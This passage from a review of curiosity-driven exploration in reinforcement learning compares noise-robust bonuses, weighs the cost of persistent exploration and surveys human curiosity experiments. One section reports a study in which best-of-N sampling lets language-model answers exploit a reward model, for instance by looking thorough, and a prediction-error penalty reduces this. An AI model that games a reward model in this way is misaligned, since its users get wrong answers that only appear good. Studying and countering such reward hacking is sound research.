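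Hou and colleagues do not explain why AMA explored so little in the version without noise. The car's motion is easy to predict, so AMA's bonus may have vanished before the car got far. But inverse-dynamics curiosity also rewards prediction error and covered 90.9%, so this can't be the whole explanation. AMA's settings may have been unsuitable. The paper does not list the values of AMA's two noise weights, and in MiniGrid changing λ alone had turned success into failure.

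This noise may also have been unusually easy for RND to learn. A random observation here consists of two numbers instead of thousands of pixels, so the predictor can learn the target's output for the whole range fairly quickly, and the bonus for noise then fades. But most real positions and velocities fall within the same range, so this training could also reduce the bonus for places the car has never reached. That would explain why RND lost some coverage without getting completely stuck, although the experiment did not test this.

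### Random pictures in Atari games

In the Atari tests, Hou and colleagues added idle actions to each game. In the noisy version, choosing one of them replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. LPM had the best score in four of six comparisons. Noise reduced its score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and raised it by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME had the best score in *Space Invaders* without noise but lost its entire score there when noise was added.

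These scores measure success in the game rather than how much the agent explored. The agents also received the game's reward, which gave them an incentive to stop looking at photographs even if their bonus favoured looking at them. MountainCar is therefore better evidence about exploration, while the Atari results are better evidence that noise need not ruin performance on a task.

Even a measure of state coverage can miss wasted effort. In *Curiosity-Critic*, RND kept spending much of its time in the noisy half of a grid, even when its input was only the agent's location. The noise was not part of that input, so it neither drew the agent in nor kept it away, and a noisy cell was as new as any other on the first visit. Those visits would count as successful exploration if the measure were the number of cells visited. *Curiosity-Critic* instead measured how accurately the agent's model predicted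 the world, and by that measure the visits were wasted.

A test can also be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) introduces a method that learns how observations follow one another. Its agent covered every cell of a 256 × 256 grid with a noisy region. The paper compares this result only with the maximum possible coverage, so it is not known whether ICM or RND would have failed there.

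### What noise-aware methods cost when there is no noise

A method that withholds its bonus for noise might also withhold it for things worth learning. In MountainCar without noise, LPM's coverage was about 15 points lower than the ensemble's and 14 points lower than that of inverse-dynamics curiosity. Both gaps are large compared with the variation between runs. Based on the averages in the table, LPM would be a better choice than the ensemble only if the chance of noise were above about 71%.

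Without noise, the ensemble had the highest coverage of all the methods. It did less well in DoorKey, a key-and-door grid world without added noise, where *ARM-FM* found ICM better and more consistent than RND and disagreement. *ARM-FM* tested all three with DQN agents in grids of several sizes, with three runs per setting, to choose a baseline for its own method. ICM made no progress on three harder tasks that required longer plans.

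LPM's disadvantage also varied between tasks. It was about seven places behind the best method in the three-room maze. In a grid world where the agent had to cross lava, LPM and ICM performed about equally well and far better than the other methods. In the ordinary version of *Montezuma's Revenge*, with no added noise, LPM reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million.

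AMA's noise estimate probably has little to do with its weaker results in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* without noise. AMA predicted raw pixels, while ICM and RND used features, and an otherwise similar agent that predicted pixels without estimating noise did only slightly better than AMA. Jarrett and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Montezuma's Revenge* without sticky actions, where adding hindsight to BYOL-Explore did not reduce the number of rooms found. Both comparisons changed only one part of the method, so they isolate the effect of handling noise on performance better than a comparison between two entirely different methods does.

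### Noise that was there from the start

The noise in these experiments was present from the start, so none of them tested what happens when it appears later. MiniGrid has seven actions, so an agent that acts at random chooses "done" about once every seven steps and sees the noise almost immediately. AMA's network learns that noise follows that action while it is still learning everything else. If a familiar button suddenly began to produce random pictures, AMA's bonus should jump and LPM's should turn negative, as in the dial example, but these experiments cannot confirm either prediction.

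These noise tests also cannot show whether a method would investigate a useful change. A bonus that ignored every surprise in a familiar place would do well in all of them, provided it still rewarded the agent for reaching new places. But it would give the agent no reason to pull the lever again after the lever's effect had reversed.

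## When continued exploration is worth its cost

An agent that ignores surprises in familiar places can miss a useful discovery, but one that follows up every surprise can get stuck on noise. Which is worse depends on how often the world changes, how much the agent gains from noticing a change, and how harmful a wasted or dangerous step is.

### The case for never stopping

An agent usually gets no signal that its environment has changed, and neither ICM nor RND can respond to a change in a place the agent no longer visits. An agent that has settled on one route will therefore miss a new shortcut unless it keeps trying other routes.

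Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider an extreme case of this argument in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They study agents whose expected reward is guaranteed to eventually approach the best they can still achieve from where they are. This guarantee holds in any environment that a computer program could describe, including one whose rules change. They prove that such an agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring.

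The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the agent tries some plan ten times and then never again. There is a possible world that matches the real one up to that point but pays the maximum reward forever after an eleventh try. Nothing in the agent's experience rules that world out, and if the agent were in it, it would fall short of the best achievable reward forever. An agent with the guarantee therefore can't stop at ten tries, or at any other number. (The proof assumes that the real world does not already offer near-maximal reward forever.)

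The guarantee covers worlds that nobody has reason to expect, and an agent that weighs possible worlds by their probability may sensibly stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action has a prior probability of one half of giving 0 forever. Otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, and on a scale where earning 1 at every step is worth 1, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that this action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent should stop trying it.

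This result depends on the agent's belief that a change becomes less likely the longer it waits. Suppose instead that at each step the second action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting to give reward. A single test is then better than never testing again once the probability that the action already gives reward exceeds 1/11, which happens about 96 steps after the last failed test. An agent that expects changes to continue at a steady rate should keep checking for them, though not at every step.

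### The case for letting the bonus fade

A bonus changes the agent's objective. Suppose a task gives a reward of 0.02 per step, and watching a noisy screen gives a weighted bonus of 0.025 per step that never fades. The best policy for the combined reward is to watch the screen and get no reward from the task. This is why Caron and colleagues want bonuses to fade to zero.

Under certain conditions, a bonus based on information gain provably goes to zero as the agent's beliefs settle on the true dynamics, and the values that the agent learns approach those of the original task. The bonus can fade slowly. For dynamics that depend on two inputs and are only moderately smooth, the proven rate is $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the amount of data, so halving the bonus takes 16 times as much data. In a noisy version of MountainCar, the expected information gain fell towards zero during training, while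 prediction error levelled off well above zero.

Defenders of persistence can reply that the proof assumes a single, fixed set of true dynamics. The dial from the earlier examples shows why this matters. Suppose an agent knows how widely the readings scatter, begins with no idea of their mean, and assumes that the mean never moves. After $n$ readings, the information it expects to gain from the next one is

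$$\tfrac{1}{2} \log\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{n}\right)$$

which is 0.35 after one reading and 0.0005 after a thousand. If the mean then jumps from 0 to 3, the expected gain goes on falling, because in this model it depends on how many readings the agent has seen and not on their values. An agent that allows for change could discount old readings so that its estimate never rests on more than about 100 of them. It would adapt to the jump much faster, but its expected gain would never drop below about 0.005. In this model, a bonus can vanish completely only if the agent has ruled out further change.

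Sceptics could also argue, from early tests on Atari games, that bonuses seldom helped at all. In their 2019 benchmark, Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge* alone. Simple random exploration did poorly on that game, while the other methods consistently reached 2,500 points. On five other games considered hard to explore, the bonuses had no visible advantage over random exploration, which scored far higher on *Gravitar*. These games were considered hard because an older, weaker algorithm had failed on them, so some of the gains credited to bonuses may have come from better learning algorithms.

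*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), a fuller version of the study, reached the same conclusions after tuning the bonuses on easy games instead. Training for a billion frames rather than 200 million did not help any of the methods on the hard games.

None of these games changes its rules during training, however, so the benchmark shows how much a bonus hurts performance in a fixed world but not whether it helps after a change. ICM and RND did about as well as random exploration on the easy games, so their bonuses did little harm there.

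The agents that explored at random also never stopped exploring, because their share of random actions fell from 100% to 1% and stayed there. Exploring this way uses few actions, but it rarely finds anything that takes several unusual moves in a row. With four possible actions, the chance of making five particular moves that the policy would not choose is (0.01/4)⁵, or about one in ten trillion per attempt. A curiosity bonus can lead the agent through such a sequence step by step, provided something along the way is unfamiliar.

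The most serious objection to persistent exploration is that it can be dangerous. This follows from the same proof that an agent with the strong guarantee must try everything. If one of the things it can try might destroy it, and the opportunity keeps recurring, the agent will eventually be destroyed. With a 1% risk per attempt, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, such an agent either destroys itself or becomes "incapacitated", meaning that it loses every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. The guarantee does not prevent this, because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its present position, so an agent in a trap with no way out counts as optimal.

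The theorem doesn't apply directly to ICM and RND, because they don't have this guarantee and don't try everything, but they can still draw an agent towards danger. The RND agent that kept jumping over a moving skull in *Montezuma's Revenge* risked only a life in a game, but a robot with the same bonus could break itself.

### A break-even rule

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose a change comes every $T$ steps. An agent that keeps exploring needs 100,000 steps to relearn after each change. From then until the next change, it earns 0.05 per step more than an agent that carries on as before. Exploring costs 0.01 per step throughout, in reward that the agent forgoes. If $T$ is at least 100,000, the net benefit per change is

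$$0.05\,(T - 100{,}000) - 0.01\,T$$

| Steps between changes | Gain | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 200,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 125,000 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 0 |
| 120,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | −200 |

The gains from continued exploration equal its losses when the environment changes every 125,000 steps. If changes come more often than every 100,000 steps, the agent never finishes relearning and gains nothing.

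If the change is pure noise, exploration gains nothing at any interval, and the agent takes a net loss, which is 5,000 when $T$ is 500,000. If some changes are noise and others are learnable, exploration is worthwhile at an interval of 500,000 steps when more than a quarter of the changes are learnable. At 200,000 steps, more than two fifths must be.

The rule treats relearning as all or nothing. If the extra reward instead rises steadily from 0 to 0.05 over the 100,000 steps, exploration breaks even when changes are only 40,000 steps apart. Without noise, exploration also probably loses less reward than the rule assumes, because a bonus that works properly fades between changes.

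A less obvious assumption is that the agent without a bonus never adapts. In Balloch's experiments, plain PPO relearned in every run after four of the five changes. Suppose the agent without a bonus also recovers, but takes 150,000 steps instead of 100,000. The bonus then adds at most 50,000 steps of recovered performance per change, worth 2,500. That exceeds the cost of 2,000 if changes come every 200,000 steps, but is only half the cost of 5,000 if they come every 500,000. When the agent would recover anyway, constant exploration is worth its cost only if changes come neither too often nor too rarely, which here means between 125,000 and 250,000 steps apart.

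Danger can outweigh the benefits of continued exploration. If breaking the agent would lose a million units of future reward, a 1.5% risk of breaking it between one change and the next cancels the entire net benefit of 15,000 in the table's best case.

### Separating the detection of change from the response

Much of the downside of continued exploration comes from using the same bonus both to detect that something is unfamiliar and to reward the agent for going there. The reward continues for as long as the prediction error lasts. Several designs separate detection from reward.

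One approach, Griesbach and D'Eramo's Stable Error-seeking Exploration (SEE), trains two policies. The task policy maximises the ordinary reward, and the exploration policy looks for errors in the task policy's value estimates. Each policy proposes an action. One value estimate measures how much better the task action is for the task, and another measures how much better the exploration action is for finding errors. The agent then chooses between them with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these advantages.

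If the task action is better for the task by 0.5 and the exploration action is better for exploration by 2, the agent explores with probability

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{0.5}} \approx 0.82$$

If the exploration advantage then shrinks to zero, the probability falls to 0.38, so the agent still explores sometimes. But the task policy's objective includes no bonus, and a user can run that policy alone when performance matters. Griesbach and D'Eramo mix the two policies during training because a task policy learns poorly from data too unlike its own behaviour.

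SEE has two more features that could help after a change, although its tests did not include a change. First, its exploration signal includes the extrinsic reward, so an SEE agent, unlike one using ICM or RND, should respond when the prize moves from the red ball to the green one. Unpredictable rewards would also attract it. Second, its exploration policy seeks the largest discounted error along its path rather than the sum of all the errors. Under this rule, the screen of coin tosses from the first section would be worth 0.25 and the new corridor up to 1, so the agent would prefer the corridor until its novelty wore off.

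A second design keeps exploration low and increases it when the agent detects a change. In the break-even example, exploring only during the 100,000 steps of relearning reduces the benefit by 1,000 per change. With changes every 500,000 steps, this design raises the net benefit from 15,000 to 19,000. Each false alarm that sets off a full burst of exploration subtracts another 1,000, so four false alarms per real change would cancel the 4,000 gain. Noticing the change 80,000 steps late would also cancel it.

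Steinparz and colleagues got DQN to recover in this way, but they supplied the exact time of each change. To detect changes on its own, an agent must distinguish a learnable change from noise, which it cannot do from the latest squared error alone. For the dial, the agent could keep a frozen copy of its old forecast and average the signed errors over ten pulls. If the mean has moved to 3, the average error will be about 3, give or take 0.16. If only the noise has risen, to a standard deviation of 3, the average will be about 0, give or take 0.95. Ten pulls are usually enough to tell the two apart, so the agent could investigate briefly after any surprise and continue only if the errors have a pattern. It would still need to check places off its usual route occasionally.

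An agent could also treat a drop in performance as a sign that the environment has changed. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) propose measuring learning progress by its absolute value, so that getting worse counts as much as getting better. In the dial example, this would turn LPM's initial penalty into a reward, giving the agent a reason to keep pulling the changed lever. But it would also remove most of LPM's ability to distinguish the learnable shift from the noise. The absolute bonuses total about 33 for the shift and 36 for the noise, compared with 0 and −36 for the signed bonuses. Both absolute bonuses fade, though, so the agent would waste only limited time on the noise.

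Other designs limit the risk of exploration. Cohen and colleagues review methods that allow only actions the agent can probably reverse, or only those likely to lead to states like ones it has seen. Others ask a person for help when no known state resembles the current one, or move the exploration into a simulator. A change in the environment weakens several of these safeguards, because the agent learned what is reversible or safe under the old rules. For example, if lava that used to be harmless becomes deadly, an agent restricted to familiar states is still allowed to enter it.

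The same paper proposes Mentee, an agent that leaves all exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next actions. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. This guarantee is weaker than finding the best possible policy, but it does not require Mentee to try everything. In a simple environment with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and agents with the stronger guarantee. However, its exploration is only as safe as the mentor's choices, and after the environment changes, the mentor may know no more about the new dangers than Mentee does.

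### The same error as a reason for caution

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, April 2026) reversed the sign of an RND-style bonus and used it as a penalty. It studied best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to a question, a second network (the reward model) scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The scores are most reliable for typical answers. The more answers the language model writes, the more likely one of them is to get a high score for a bad reason, such as looking thorough, which is a form of reward hacking. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% when N reached 512.

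To counter this, they trained a predictor on typical answers to reproduce features from inside the reward model. As with RND, a large error suggests that an answer is unlike the training data. They subtracted the error from the reward model's score:

$$\text{cautious score} = \text{score} - \lambda \, \lVert \text{prediction} - \text{features} \rVert^2$$

With this penalty, accuracy at N = 512 was 81.1%. In one example, a long but wrong answer fell from 1st to 996th out of 1,000.

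The penalty also helped on harder problems that the predictor had not trained on, but the reward model was so unreliable there that including its score lowered accuracy. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy at N = 512 was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with the combined score, and 22.1% with the penalty alone, which picks the most typical answer.

RND's original target, a random network, was much less useful than the reward model's features. On GSM8K at the same penalty strength, the random network raised final accuracy from 71.2% to 74.9%, while the features raised it to 81.0%. Unfamiliarity measured with a random network is evidently a weaker sign that a score is wrong. Yu and colleagues also found that a larger predictor matched the features more closely (an error of 0.127 instead of 0.242) but gave a lower final accuracy, 80.2% instead of 82.2%. RND's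 predictor can also be too good, when it generalises too far.

Whether a system should seek or avoid prediction error depends on what happens after a mistake. An exploring agent that tries something unfamiliar sees the result and can do better next time. A system that picks an unfamiliar answer gets no such correction, and the answer's score is more likely to be wrong. An agent in a changed environment may need to be curious in a simulator or under supervision, and cautious where errors would do serious harm.

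But a caution signal misses the same changes as the bonus it comes from. RND's error would rise at repainted walls, which are harmless, but not at a familiar lever that had become dangerous. ICM's error would rise in response to the lever's new effect, but only after the agent had pulled it.

### People and random distractions

People also choose between returning to what they know and looking further, and experiments suggest that randomness distracts them too. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people guessed which foods cartoon monsters liked. In three families of monsters, the preferences followed rules of increasing difficulty, and in the fourth they were random. After some practice with each family, participants chose which family to guess about on each of 250 turns. Those told to learn as much as possible about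 all four families and to expect a test chose the random one on 36.92% of their turns, compared with 23.43% for those without this instruction.

The researchers then modelled each person's choices using recent accuracy and learning progress, which they measured as the change in accuracy within the last 15 attempts at a family. Among people whose choices mainly followed progress, 64.29% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 34.98% of those who mainly sought out low accuracy. These two strategies parallel rewarding improvement and rewarding error. However, Ten and colleagues grouped people by how they had behaved rather than assigning them strategies, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, also found that people stayed longer in an environment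 when they were making more progress there. Both novelty and expected progress influenced where they went next.

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported less sensible behaviour. Its 57 participants moved through a network of 61 images by clicking on disks. Fifty of the images formed a random region, where each image had two disks that led to another of the fifty at random and a third that always led out. Participants had to reach a goal image five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the network made it almost impossible to reach more than one of them. Which one varied from person to person.

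People who had found only the 2-franc goal searched longest, and their searches did not get shorter over the remaining four rounds. Some who had found the 4-franc goal also kept exploring the random region, although there was nothing better to find. Afterwards, 30 of the 57 could draw the whole path to the goal, so confusion about the layout does not obviously explain their behaviour. The researchers compare it to endless scrolling on social media. A model driven by novelty, meaning rarely seen images, matched people's choices better than models driven by surprise or information gain.

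The two studies used different tasks, which makes their findings easier to reconcile. Ten and colleagues gave people a few activities that soon became familiar, and immediate feedback on every guess made progress easy to notice. Modirshanechi and colleagues asked people to find something valuable in an unknown network, with no sign of progress along the way. *Novelty is not surprise*, an earlier study of a similar search task, also found that novelty best explained people's choices, but suggested that seeking uncertainty might make more sense if the aim were to map the environment accurately.

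In the Swiss-franc experiment, people explored more when they stood to gain more, as the break-even rule recommends. Those who could still hope to double their reward searched longest. But they spent too much of the search in the one region where more looking could not help.
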